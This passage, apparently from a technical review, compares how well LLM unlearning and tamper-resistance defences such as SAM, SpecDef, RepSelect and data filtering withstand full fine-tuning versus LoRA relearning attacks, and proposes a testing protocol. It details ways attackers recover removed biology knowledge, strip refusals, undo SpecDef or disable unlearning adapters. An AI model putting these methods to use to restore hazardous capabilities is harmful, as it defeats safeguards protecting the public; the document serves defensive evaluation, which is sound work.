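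Abitante and colleagues don't report the rank or size of the changes, and they don't run a relearning attack, but one of their results bears on rank. With gradient ascent on the novels, LoRA lowered the score on forget-set questions to zero, while full fine-tuning left it at 34.6, and the two methods preserved nearly equal ability. They tried LoRA ranks from 16 to 128, so a change of rank 128 or less removed knowledge that full fine-tuning had left accessible.

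The plots of attention matrices in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) show larger changes in deeper layers than in shallow ones. A LoRA attack that skipped the deep layers might therefore do worse than full fine-tuning, while one that adapted every layer should not have this disadvantage. Running LoRA separately on the shallow and deep halves of a model would show whether this matters.

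### Do the two attacks damage the model differently?

Attackers usually want a model that still works, so they benefit from a method that does less damage. LoRA often does less damage than full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming questions, then gave them three tests of common sense and science. The average score was 41.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.9% after LoRA at rank 64. The difference was small in mathematics, and LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

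LoRA may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore compared small language models that had reached about the same accuracy on their new tasks, and LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, however, it forgot more.

"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traces LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions". A matrix can be split into pieces, each with a singular value that gives its size and singular vectors that give its direction. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that doesn't closely resemble any singular vector of the original. Among the vectors with the ten largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, the intruder dimensions disappeared when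 the LoRA rank was 2,048.

Shuttleworth and colleagues showed that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, they shrank the largest one in each matrix to 30% of its size, which undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

The nearest evidence from unlearning is about removing knowledge rather than recovering it. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) trained a multimodal model to reply that it doesn't know. The model's scores on the retain set fell to about 0.1 or below with full fine-tuning but stayed above 0.5 with LoRA. If attacks that recover knowledge behave the same way, a limit on how much ability the model may lose would favour LoRA.

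But less forgetting could also hurt a LoRA attacker. The model learned its unlearning too, and an attack succeeds only if the model loses it. LoRA may preserve the unlearning along with the model's other behaviour. It is an open question which effect is stronger on an unlearned model, and experiments on ordinary tasks can't settle it because their models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

A tester could save many checkpoints from both attacks and compare their forget accuracy at equal retain accuracy. If LoRA recovered more knowledge, its gentler changes would be an advantage. The tester could then shrink the intruder dimensions in the LoRA-attacked models. If the recovered knowledge disappeared, the recovery would depend on a kind of change that full fine-tuning rarely makes. If it stayed, as accuracy did on the ordinary tasks, the intruder dimensions would be a side effect of LoRA rather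 than how it gets past the unlearning.

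## Which kinds of defence carry over from one attack to the other?

A LoRA attacker starts from the same unlearned weights as a full fine-tuning attacker but trains differently. A defence that makes training difficult might therefore fail against LoRA, while one that removes the knowledge should leave nothing for either attack to recover. If so, resistance to full fine-tuning should carry over to LoRA more reliably when the defence removes knowledge. Most defences fall somewhere between these two kinds.

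### Flatter loss around the unlearned weights

An unlearned model can sit on a narrow peak, where the model predicts forget-set text badly at exactly the current weights but much better a short distance away. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), originally a method for helping models generalise, looks for weights whose neighbours also do well on the training objective. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use it to find unlearned weights whose neighbours have forgotten too. They solve

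min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ ℓ_r(θ) ].

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten, δ is a change to the weights, and ρ limits the length of that change. The inner maximisation models the attack by searching for the small change that restores the most knowledge. The outer minimisation searches for weights where even that change restores little.

Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope near θ. The worst change then points along the gradient, δ = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖, and the forget loss becomes roughly

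ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖.

SAM therefore penalises steep slopes as well as remembered text.

In principle, SAM protects against both attack families. A merged LoRA update is one possible weight change δ, so within the radius ρ it can't do more harm than the worst δ. But Fan and colleagues set ρ to only 0.01. With Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the first step of full fine-tuning moves each of seven billion weights by about 10⁻⁵, a total distance of 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.84, or roughly 80 times the radius. At the same learning rate, a rank-16 LoRA attack with the settings used against TAR would move the weights about 0.06, six times the radius, so both attacks would leave the protected region on their first step. SAM may still help beyond the radius, because most changes of a given length do less harm than the worst one, but its objective doesn't guarantee this.

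Their tests on WMDP's biology questions used 20 to 60 examples from the forget set. The table shows the results converted to forget accuracy. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
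| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM helped every method, but RMU only slightly. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while a relearning attack can change all of them. Applying SAM's perturbations to layers 1 to 7 made RMU more robust than applying them to layers 5 to 7 alone. This matters for LoRA too, because the attacker can choose to adapt layers that the defence never flattened. Fan and colleagues write the attack as a general change δ to the weights and don't say whether they used full fine-tuning or LoRA, so their results can't show whether robustness to one carries over to the other.

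An independent test suggests there may be little resistance to carry over. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked public versions of several unlearned models with full fine-tuning at five learning rates. They stopped when accuracy on WMDP biology questions passed 60% or when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, had doubled. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, NPO with SAM lasted 43 steps and plain NPO 40. Both models passed 60% at four of the rates. SAM's clearest advantage among those was 63 steps against 46, and plain NPO's results there had a standard deviation of 25.

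Their attack was much stronger than Fan and colleagues' because it trained on 1,020 of the benchmark's questions and tested on 255 others. The model without any unlearning also rose from 48% to above 60%, so the attack must have taught the models something new, perhaps only how to handle the question format. The number of steps therefore measures learning speed as well as recovery.

### Slower training by design

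Rosati and colleagues also developed SpecDef (spectral deformation), a defence that makes training unstable without changing what the model computes. The developer applies it once, before releasing the model.

1. Choose a few weight matrices, five in most of the experiments.
2. Multiply the 25 largest singular values of each one by a large number m.
3. Next to each matrix, insert an extra layer that shrinks those values back.

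Each pair of layers does the same job as the original matrix. Even when m was one billion, benchmark scores changed by at most about one point.

SpecDef hinders training by making the model's output more sensitive to small changes in some weights. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 1. With m = 1,000, SpecDef replaces this with a multiplication by 1,000 and then by 0.001. The output is the same, but any change to the second number now has 1,000 times the effect. If training moves it by 0.00001, the output changes by 1%. With m = 1,000,000, the same movement would change the output by 1,000%. On a squared-error loss, curvature grows with the square of m, so with m = 1,000, gradient descent needs a learning rate a million times smaller for that weight to remain stable.

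Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with m = 10,000 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with a method called ELM. Without SpecDef, full fine-tuning raised accuracy above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef, every run doubled the model's perplexity within a few dozen steps, and accuracy stayed around 20%. They count a broken model as a successful defence because the attacker wants a working one.

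#### The LoRA test

The LoRA test used a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and a different goal, stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. The attack adapted feed-forward matrices in three layers at rank 8. Without SpecDef, it needed 193 to 580 steps. When SpecDef changed five layers with m = 10,000, every run broke the model within ten steps.

With m = 1,000, SpecDef failed. At the lowest learning rate, the attack reached its goal in an average of 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. A weak version of SpecDef can speed up an attack because larger gradients help the attacker as long as training doesn't diverge.

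Changing a single layer wasn't enough to stop LoRA, including when Rosati and colleagues used it to restore nudity to an image generator that had unlearned it. With SpecDef at m = 10,000, changing one layer left an average of 313 detections of nudity, compared with 311 without the defence, while changing 25 layers left none. Changing one layer was also unreliable against full fine-tuning. In a test of refusals on an eight-billion-parameter model with m = 5,000, changing one or two layers broke only some of the attacked models, whereas changing five broke all of them.

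LoRA should still be harder for SpecDef to stop than full fine-tuning, because the attacker can leave most matrices frozen. If the attacker trains neither a matrix that SpecDef changed nor the layer next to it, the product of the two stays equal to the original matrix. In exact arithmetic, the loss then has its original curvature in all the other weights. Full fine-tuning trains every layer, including the changed ones, unless the attacker freezes them.

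The GPT-OSS-20B result doesn't fit this argument neatly. The usual SpecDef setup doesn't change the two kinds of feed-forward matrix that LoRA adapted in that test. If Rosati and colleagues used this setup, the attack should have succeeded, unless it also trained the inserted layers or rounding errors prevented exact cancellation. Repeating the test with all the changed and inserted layers frozen would show which explanation is right.

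The range of learning rates is another reason for caution. The LoRA attacks used rates of 10⁻⁴ and above. LoRA's best rate is, as a rule, about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so these attacks correspond to full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ and above, yet the full fine-tuning attacks went down to 10⁻⁶. The LoRA test therefore left out the lowest-rate attacks, which are the most likely to get past a defence based on instability. SpecDef disrupted both kinds of attack, but the two tests differed in model, goal and learning rates, so they don't show that the defence carries over from one to the other.

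#### Why an informed attacker can undo it

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge each changed matrix with its inserted layer. They also prove that the defence has a more general limit, because an attacker can split a matrix whose largest singular value is M into k layers, each with a largest singular value of only M^(1/k). This adds at most k − 1 layers for each original one, so the attacker's computation grows in proportion to k.

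They tested this on a model with one changed layer. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Defender's multiplier | Extra layers needed | Multiplier left in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 | 316 |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | 3 | 178 |

With one layer fewer, the attacks on the second and third models left a multiplier of 1,000 and failed. After SpecDef changed every layer of a small model, the attacker had to make the model four to ten times larger.

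The proof assumes that the defender slows training by enlarging singular values. Rosati and colleagues argue that this is the only way to slow training without limit while leaving the model's behaviour intact. They conclude that such methods can prevent accidental misuse but can't offer security against a capable attacker. An attacker who restores normal singular values can then use either full fine-tuning or LoRA, so this conclusion applies to both.

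### A delay that depends on the optimizer

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn slow relearning into a score. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error at every step:

delay = Σ [error after t steps − error of a model fully trained on the forget set].

Their unlearning method is designed to cause a long delay. At each step it trains on the retain set, applies gradient ascent to the forget set, shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise. If each step kept 99% of each weight, 37% of the original value would remain after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰), not counting what the training restores. The noise can permanently destroy information, so the method combines some removal with obstruction.

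The theory behind it covers a narrower case. For a convex loss and plain gradient descent with a step size of 1/λ₁, Tran and Woo prove that

0 ≤ delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (starting loss − lowest possible loss),

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures. This limits how long relearning can take. A defender needs the opposite guarantee, that relearning can't be quick, and the lower limit here is zero.

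The earlier two-weight example, with curvature 1 in x and 100 in y, shows how much the delay depends on the attack. If y starts at its best value of zero, gradient descent on both weights with a step size of 0.01 has a delay of about 25, within the bound of 50. An attacker who trains only x in the same model can use a step size of 1 and finish in one step, for a delay of 0.5. Switching to Adam can also close much of the gap.

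LoRA trains two low-rank matrices, A and B, instead of the original weights, and the loss has different curvatures in A and B. A long delay in relearning under full gradient descent is therefore weak evidence of a long delay under LoRA, or under full fine-tuning with Adam. Relearning may also behave differently in language models than in the image classifiers and image generators that Tran and Woo study.

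### Unlearning away from the strongest directions

Minor component unlearning (MCU), a method from Xiao and colleagues, removes the directions in which activations vary most, where relearning easily reverses any change, before it computes the unlearning loss. The loss then acts mainly on directions in which they vary less.

They combined MCU with two losses, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values. They also tried MCU with an earlier technique, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes strong directions from the weight updates instead of from the loss. The table gives post-attack forget accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

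| Loss | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

MCU did little by itself, and most of the improvement with MLP Breaking came from CIR. The low score of 31.6% therefore supports avoiding strong directions in general more than it supports MCU.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), from the researchers who devised CIR, takes that idea further. It decomposes the weight gradient on the forget set into singular directions and weakens the 512 strongest before updating the model. It multiplies each by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the direction's singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the 512, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its size. RepSelect does this on both the input and the output side of each feed-forward matrix, and needs only a single update.

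The RepSelect paper simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on forget data to test whether an attacker would change the weights in different directions from the unlearning. Of the attacker's weight change within the analysed directions, 34% fell in the 50 strongest. Standard unlearning methods placed 33–41% of their changes there, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

The main test fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten passes over related data and kept the attacker's best result. Across three models and five data sets, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers, measured after the attack, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method. This ratio is less decisive than it sounds because it doesn't show how much probability was left. If the best standard method lowered the probability by 0.005, a fortyfold improvement would be a drop of 0.2. Every method had to stop once it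 had slightly disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and on the biology data only RepSelect unlearned much within that limit.

Sondej and colleagues used 30 trials to tune each method to withstand the fine-tuning attack. This is a fair way to compare defences against that attack, but it may overstate how well they would withstand an attack that uses a different kind of update.

RepSelect uses LoRA during unlearning. The developer first trains a LoRA adapter for one pass over the forget set, so that the unwanted behaviour is fully active, then computes the unlearning update with the adapter in place and later discards the adapter. Unlearned models were less robust when the adapter was left out. Using it exposes RepSelect to LoRA during training, much as TAR's training exposed TAR to full fine-tuning, but doesn't test the finished model against a LoRA attack.

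There are reasons to expect MCU and RepSelect to resist LoRA at least as well as they resist full fine-tuning. With plain gradient descent, LoRA's matrix A turns towards the input directions with the strongest gradients, which are largely the ones these methods avoid. With Adam, full fine-tuning spreads its changes across many directions and might reach weak ones that a low-rank update would miss. However, A starts with random directions, which could happen to include some of the weak ones.

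Xiao and colleagues found that strong directions recover most under both attack families, which offers partial support. But they studied ordinary unlearning losses, so their finding doesn't show how well an MCU model resists LoRA. The headline results for RepSelect don't separate the two families, so it's unclear whether its defence carries over.

### A separate block for each part of the data

If ordinary unlearning hides all the knowledge behind one shared block, an attacker can remove that block using only part of the forget set. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to build several blocks instead. When the forget set is split into three parts, A, B and C, their method has three stages.

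1. Unlearn A while retaining B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so it should create a block that affects A alone. Fine-tuning on B may remove the blocks from the second and third stages, but removing the first would not improve performance on B.

Qian and colleagues tested this idea on a small classifier, with the data to be unlearned split into two parts, A and B. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A to 93%. After Layered Unlearning, it raised accuracy on A to only 30%, but relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. They found the same one-way protection in language models with RMU, so an attacker who has examples from the first part can recover more than one who has examples only from the last.

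Changing the format of the attack data weakened the protection, even when the attack family stayed the same. When Qian and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with ordinary text on the same subjects, recovery rose by an average of 5% for plain RMU. For layered RMU, recovery rose by 10% when the attacker trained on later parts and the test covered earlier ones.

A stays protected because training on B doesn't push the model to recover it. This is true of both attacks, so the mechanism gives no strong reason to expect LoRA to recover A better than full fine-tuning does. The choice of matrices could still matter, because in a one-layer transformer the resistance depended on the attention components, which a LoRA attack that adapts only feed-forward matrices would leave unchanged. Qian and colleagues' main comparisons vary the data rather than the type of attack, so they don't settle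 whether the protection carries over.

### Knowledge never learned

Developers can also filter the pretraining data, removing documents on the unwanted subject. A perfect filter would satisfy Deeb and Roger's definition of ideal unlearning, because the weights would contain no information about the missing facts. Real filters miss some documents, and a model may work out some facts from permitted text. Filtering also has to happen before an expensive training run, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

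O'Brien and colleagues took this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Rosati and colleagues included one of the resulting public models, trained with a strong filter, in their full fine-tuning test. The table shows how many steps it took for each model to pass 60% on the biology questions.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 20 steps | 10 steps |
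| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 43 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Strong data filter | 40.8% | still at 47.6% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

The filtered model lasted longest of the four, even though it started with a higher score than the two unlearned models. That score was well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some relevant knowledge may have got through the filter, or some of the questions may be answerable from general knowledge.

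The filtered model also had a different base model from the others. Even the unfiltered version of that base learned effectively only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, so the slow progress at 10⁻⁵ may partly reflect a base that is slow to fine-tune. At the higher rate, the attack reached 61.8%. Some of this was probably new learning rather than recovery, because the attack trained the model on more than a thousand questions from the benchmark.

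This test didn't include LoRA, but filtering is the defence with the best reason, in theory, to carry over. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it. LoRA learns about as well as full fine-tuning from small data sets and tends to fall behind on large ones, so it shouldn't have an advantage when both attacks are well tuned. The most serious threat to a filtered model would then be full fine-tuning on a lot of relevant text. Attacking the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart with both methods would test this prediction and control for the slow base model.

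### Removal compared with obstruction

| Defence | Mechanism | Attacks tested | Carry-over from full fine-tuning to LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Flattens the forget loss near the unlearned weights | Relearning of unstated family; full fine-tuning by Rosati and colleagues | Not shown, and little resistance to full fine-tuning |
| SpecDef | Enlarges curvature so that training diverges | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | Disrupted both, but on different models and tasks |
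| Relearning delay | Adds noise and aims for slow relearning | Theory covers plain gradient descent | Not covered by the theory |
| MCU | Unlearns in weak activation directions | Relearning; full and LoRA analysis of ordinary unlearning | Premise supported for both, resistance not shown |
| RepSelect | Weakens the strongest gradient directions | Fine-tuning; LoRA used within the defence | Open |
| Layered Unlearning | Builds separate blocks for parts of the data | Fine-tuning on questions and on text | Open |
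| Data filtering | Keeps the knowledge out of pretraining | Full fine-tuning by Rosati and colleagues | Expected in theory, not tested there |

SpecDef gives a good reason to prefer removal. It shows that two models can compute exactly the same thing even though one is easy to fine-tune and the other almost impossible. Resistance to training therefore depends on how the weights represent a computation, and an attacker who has the weights can change that representation. LoRA does this in a modest way by training A and B in place of the matrix W. But changing the representation can't restore information that has been removed.

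This argument applies only partly to MCU and RepSelect, which aim to remove knowledge but also rely on attacks changing certain directions slowly. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, a long enough attack reverses the change in every direction, although they argue that weak directions are also hard to reconstruct because the relevant gradients tend to cancel out. How much protection remains against LoRA therefore has to be measured.

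None of the tests in the table attacks the same unlearned model with both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same data and budget. TAR and margin calibration have been tested in more closely matched comparisons, and LoRA usually recovered more than the corresponding full fine-tuning attack. But neither defence is a clear example of removal, so the best test of the idea is still missing.

The results are also hard to compare because the studies use different measures. Fan and colleagues report accuracy after a few dozen examples, Rosati and colleagues count steps to a fixed score, and Sondej and colleagues compare drops in answer probability. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, replacing questions with text changed recovery by up to 10%, which is larger than some of the differences between defences. If one study used full fine-tuning and another used LoRA, a gap between their results could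 easily come from choices like these.

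## How to test a defence against both attack families

To find out whether resistance to full fine-tuning extends to LoRA, a tester has to attack the same unlearned model with both methods, under limits set before the first run.

### The threat, the budget and the released weights

The tester first specifies who the attacker is. Someone who downloads the weights can train any layer, repeat an attack many times and keep the best result. A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a private model may only get the settings the company offers. The tester then fixes the relearn set, the maximum number of steps, the compute and the number of configurations. The tester also sets a pass mark in advance, for example a post-attack forget accuracy no more than five points above that of a model that never had the knowledge. Without these limits, testers could stop searching early because they like the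 defence, or keep going until an attack works because they doubt it.

The attack should start from the weights as the developer will release them. This matters most when the developer unlearned with LoRA, because the update may be stored as a separate adapter or merged into the model's weights. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that unlearns through LoRA adapters, and lists as a benefit that disabling the adapters leaves the original model intact. This helps a developer who wants to undo the unlearning, but anyone who downloads the model with separate adapters can also disable them, without any training.

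Merging an adapter into the model can also change the result of an attack. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compares attacks on an adapter with attacks that train a fresh LoRA on the merged model. After ten training pairs, the adapter had already failed, but evaluators flagged only 2.2% and 3.3% of the merged model's held-out answers in two runs. After twenty-five pairs, they flagged 88.3%. The experiment concerns deceptive behaviour rather than knowledge, but it gives a good reason to try several sizes of relearn set, since a test that ended at ten pairs would have shown almost complete resistance.

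### Two kinds of unlearning, two kinds of attack

To support a claim about an unlearning method, a tester should apply it once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, then attack each of the two models with both full and LoRA fine-tuning. This shows whether one attack is stronger in general or only does well on models unlearned in the same way. A developer with one finished model can skip the second unlearning run and attack that model both ways.

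Published tests often cover only some combinations of unlearning method and attack. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, for example, tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks only on the models it had unlearned with full fine-tuning.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) proposes an extra stage after ordinary unlearning. It reports full fine-tuning attacks on TOFU models from four unlearning methods, each with and without that stage. The extra stage reduced recovery for every method, whether the attack data included forget-set examples or consisted of unrelated instructions. Comparing each method with and without a defence shows what the defence adds. Running the same comparisons under LoRA would show whether the improvement carries over.

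### A separate search for each family

Each attack family needs its own learning-rate search, because the best rate for LoRA is typically about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A tester could start with 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ for LoRA. If the strongest attack uses a rate at the edge of its range, the tester should extend the range. Both searches should include a long warm-up, which made an unreliable full fine-tuning attack on TAR reliable.

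For LoRA, the tester also has to vary the rank and the layers. One of the calibrated models discussed earlier resisted LoRA at rank 8 but not at rank 32, so testing a single rank isn't enough. The tests should apply LoRA to the attention matrices only, the feed-forward matrices only, and both. If the defence changed particular layers, some runs in both attack families should freeze those layers, since a full fine-tuning attacker can freeze layers too.

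*Distance Is Not Enough* varies the learning rate, optimiser, data and length of a relearning attack on TOFU. In all eight variants that worked, a method called FRP allowed the least recovery of any unlearned model. Even this modest search is much better evidence than a single attack. But FRP's utility score was only 0.405 before the attack, against 0.593 for a reference model trained without the forget set, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model.

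Varying one setting at a time also misses combinations. With four settings and three values for each, varying them one at a time takes 9 runs, while trying every combination takes 81. A high learning rate might fail with the standard warm-up but succeed with a longer one, and only the full search is sure to test that pair. An adaptive search like TamperBench's is a reasonable compromise.

### Repeated runs, peaks and final scores

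Reruns of the attacks on TAR have shown that the result of a single run can depend a lot on luck. The tester should therefore repeat the strongest configurations in each family, perhaps five times each, with a new seed each time. The new seed changes the order of the data in both families, and for LoRA it should also change the random starting values of A.

Each run needs measurements during training as well as at the end. Recovery can peak early and then fall as the model overfits the relearn set, and an attacker would use the checkpoint from the peak. The final score helps show whether recovery was still rising when the training budget ran out. If it was, the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a slightly longer attack.

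Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy introduces a small upward bias. With 1,273 questions and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If a tester measured twenty checkpoints with equal true accuracy and independent errors of this size, the highest measured accuracy would be about 2.4 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using half the questions to choose the checkpoint and the other half to score it.

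### A check on general ability

A model that can no longer answer any question will also fail the forget-set questions, so the tester has to measure general ability before and after the attack. If the model was broken before the attack, its low forget accuracy is not useful evidence of unlearning. If the attack broke it, the defence stopped that particular run, but a gentler attack might still succeed.

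Multiple-choice tests aren't enough to evaluate a defence, so a tester should also include at least one task in which the model writes its own answer. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU models did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but the NPO model did much worse on open tasks that tested instruction-following and arithmetic. When asked an open question about forgotten material, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string.

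### A model that never had the knowledge

The last step is to run the same attacks on the control, a model that never learned the forget set. The control needs both LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks because the two methods may teach new facts at different speeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models start at 26%.

| Attack | Unlearned model after attack | Never-trained model after attack | Difference |
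|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
| LoRA | 48% | 42% | 6 points |

LoRA gives the higher score, but most of its gain could be new learning. Full fine-tuning appears to have recovered more of the unlearned knowledge. The subtraction is only approximate, because a model with traces of that knowledge might also learn the attack data faster.

On TOFU the control takes little compute, since the tester only needs to fine-tune the base model without the forgotten authors. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes such a model in its attack results. For knowledge from pretraining, an exact control would require a second pretraining run. A model pretrained on filtered data can serve instead if it has the same design and there is a matching model pretrained on unfiltered data for comparison.

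Another option is to attack with some facts and test on others, as Deeb and Roger did. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used this approach on an unlearned model with five topics. After relearning two of them, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics at 200 steps, 8 at 600 steps and 9 at 1,000. In a test within one topic, relearning two questions for 1,000 steps restored none of the other 18. These results are encouraging for the defence, but the samples are small, and a score of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 15%.

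### Three ways to match the budgets

"The same budget" can mean the same number of steps, the same compute or the same amount of searching. Which attack is stronger can depend on which of these is held equal, as in this invented example.

| What is equal | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps on the same data | 45% | 40% | Which update recovers more from the same training examples? |
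| Compute, allowing LoRA 150 steps | 45% | 47% | Which attack recovers more for the same computing cost? |
| 40 configurations, best result kept | 58% | 58% | How much can a persistent attacker recover with each family? |

Running both attacks for the same number of training steps suits a study of how full fine-tuning and LoRA updates work. Both attacks see the same examples in the same order, so a difference in results can't come from the data. But the same number of steps can move the weights by different amounts, so each attack needs a suitable learning rate.

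With equal compute, LoRA can run more steps than full fine-tuning. A step of full fine-tuning has three parts that take roughly equal compute: running the model forwards, passing the error back through the layers, and computing a gradient for every weight. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third part, so 1,000 full steps take about as much compute as 1,500 LoRA steps. The published estimates for the TAR attacks imply a smaller advantage, about 1,250 LoRA steps for every 1,000 full steps.

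Memory is a different kind of limit, because an attacker without enough of it for full fine-tuning can't compensate by training for more steps. For a model with eight billion weights, full fine-tuning with Adam has to store the weights, their gradients and two running averages. At two bytes per value, that takes 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 gigabytes. LoRA needs about 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights and little for gradients and running averages. Both methods also need memory for activations.

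For a decision about releasing weights, the most relevant comparison gives full fine-tuning and LoRA the same number of trials, because a real attacker will try more than one configuration. LoRA has more settings to search, so the tester should report each attack's best result after 10, 20 and 40 trials. If LoRA's best result is still improving at 40, its search was probably too short.

### Why an average can hide a successful attack

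Suppose a defence faces 24 full fine-tuning attacks that each end at 30%, and two LoRA attacks that each end at 65%. These numbers are invented, although the split matches TAR's list of test attacks. The average is

(24 × 30 + 2 × 65) / 26 = 32.7%.

A reader who sees only the 32.7% average would probably conclude that the defence works, yet both LoRA attacks restored most of the knowledge, and an attacker who has the weights can use LoRA and get 65%. The average depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester included. If the tester had run 13 from each family, it would have been 47.5% with the same model and the same attacks.

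Testers should report the worst case in each family, here 30% for full fine-tuning and 65% for LoRA. A single worst case across both families would show that the defence failed, but not against which family.

The worst case tends to rise with the number of attempts. If two equally strong attack families produce results spread evenly between 30% and 60%, the best of five attempts will average 55% and the best of forty about 59%. Giving both families the same number of attempts removes this bias. Rerunning the best configuration with new seeds then shows whether its score was mostly luck.

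### TRIAGE: one LoRA attack on many methods

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* is mainly about measuring where an unlearning method changes a model, but it also applies the single LoRA attack mentioned earlier to 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The attack makes five passes over 50 forget-set documents, or about 63 steps.

The table averages the results for WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.0%. The last column is calculated from the published scores. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO trains the model to prefer a replacement answer to the original one.

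| Method | Before attack | After attack | Points regained | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 | 98% |
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 | 99% |
| SimNPO | 38.8% | 56.1% | 17.3 | 95% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 | 95% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 | 111% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.0 | 0% |

TRIAGE ranks the models by points regained. A single attack can support a claim about their order, because every model faced the same test, but this order is a poor measure of resistance. Adaptive-RMU regained five times as many points as DPO mainly because it had lost far more. The first five models all ended within two points of one another, near the original score. The attack was too strong to separate them, so ranking their resistance would require a weaker one, such as the same attack with five documents.

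The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that models whose internal sensitivity to forget-set text had changed more also regained more points (rank correlation 0.65). This may only mean that larger changes suppress more knowledge, leaving more to regain.

The attack shows that the first five models aren't robust. It used few documents and a learning rate that is low for LoRA, so its success is stronger evidence than success with more documents and a higher learning rate would be. New learning probably explains little of that success. Three other methods had barely changed the model, and the attack raised their scores by less than one point. Those models still had the knowledge, so they aren't a substitute for a control that was never trained on it, but their small gains suggest that the documents added little to what the original model knew.

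Gradient ascent appeared perfectly resistant, but a check of the model's general ability showed that it had fallen to 26.8%, close to guessing. Even such a collapse doesn't guarantee protection, because fine-tuning can evidently repair some broken models. On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent also reduced general ability to about 26%, but the same LoRA attack regained 16.5 points.

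TRIAGE tests only one of the four combinations relevant to carry-over, LoRA unlearning with a LoRA attack. It doesn't show what full fine-tuning would recover, or whether other ranks, layers or learning rates would recover anything from the collapsed models. It also can't show whether the attack benefited from training the same matrices as the unlearning.

### Can one attack predict another?

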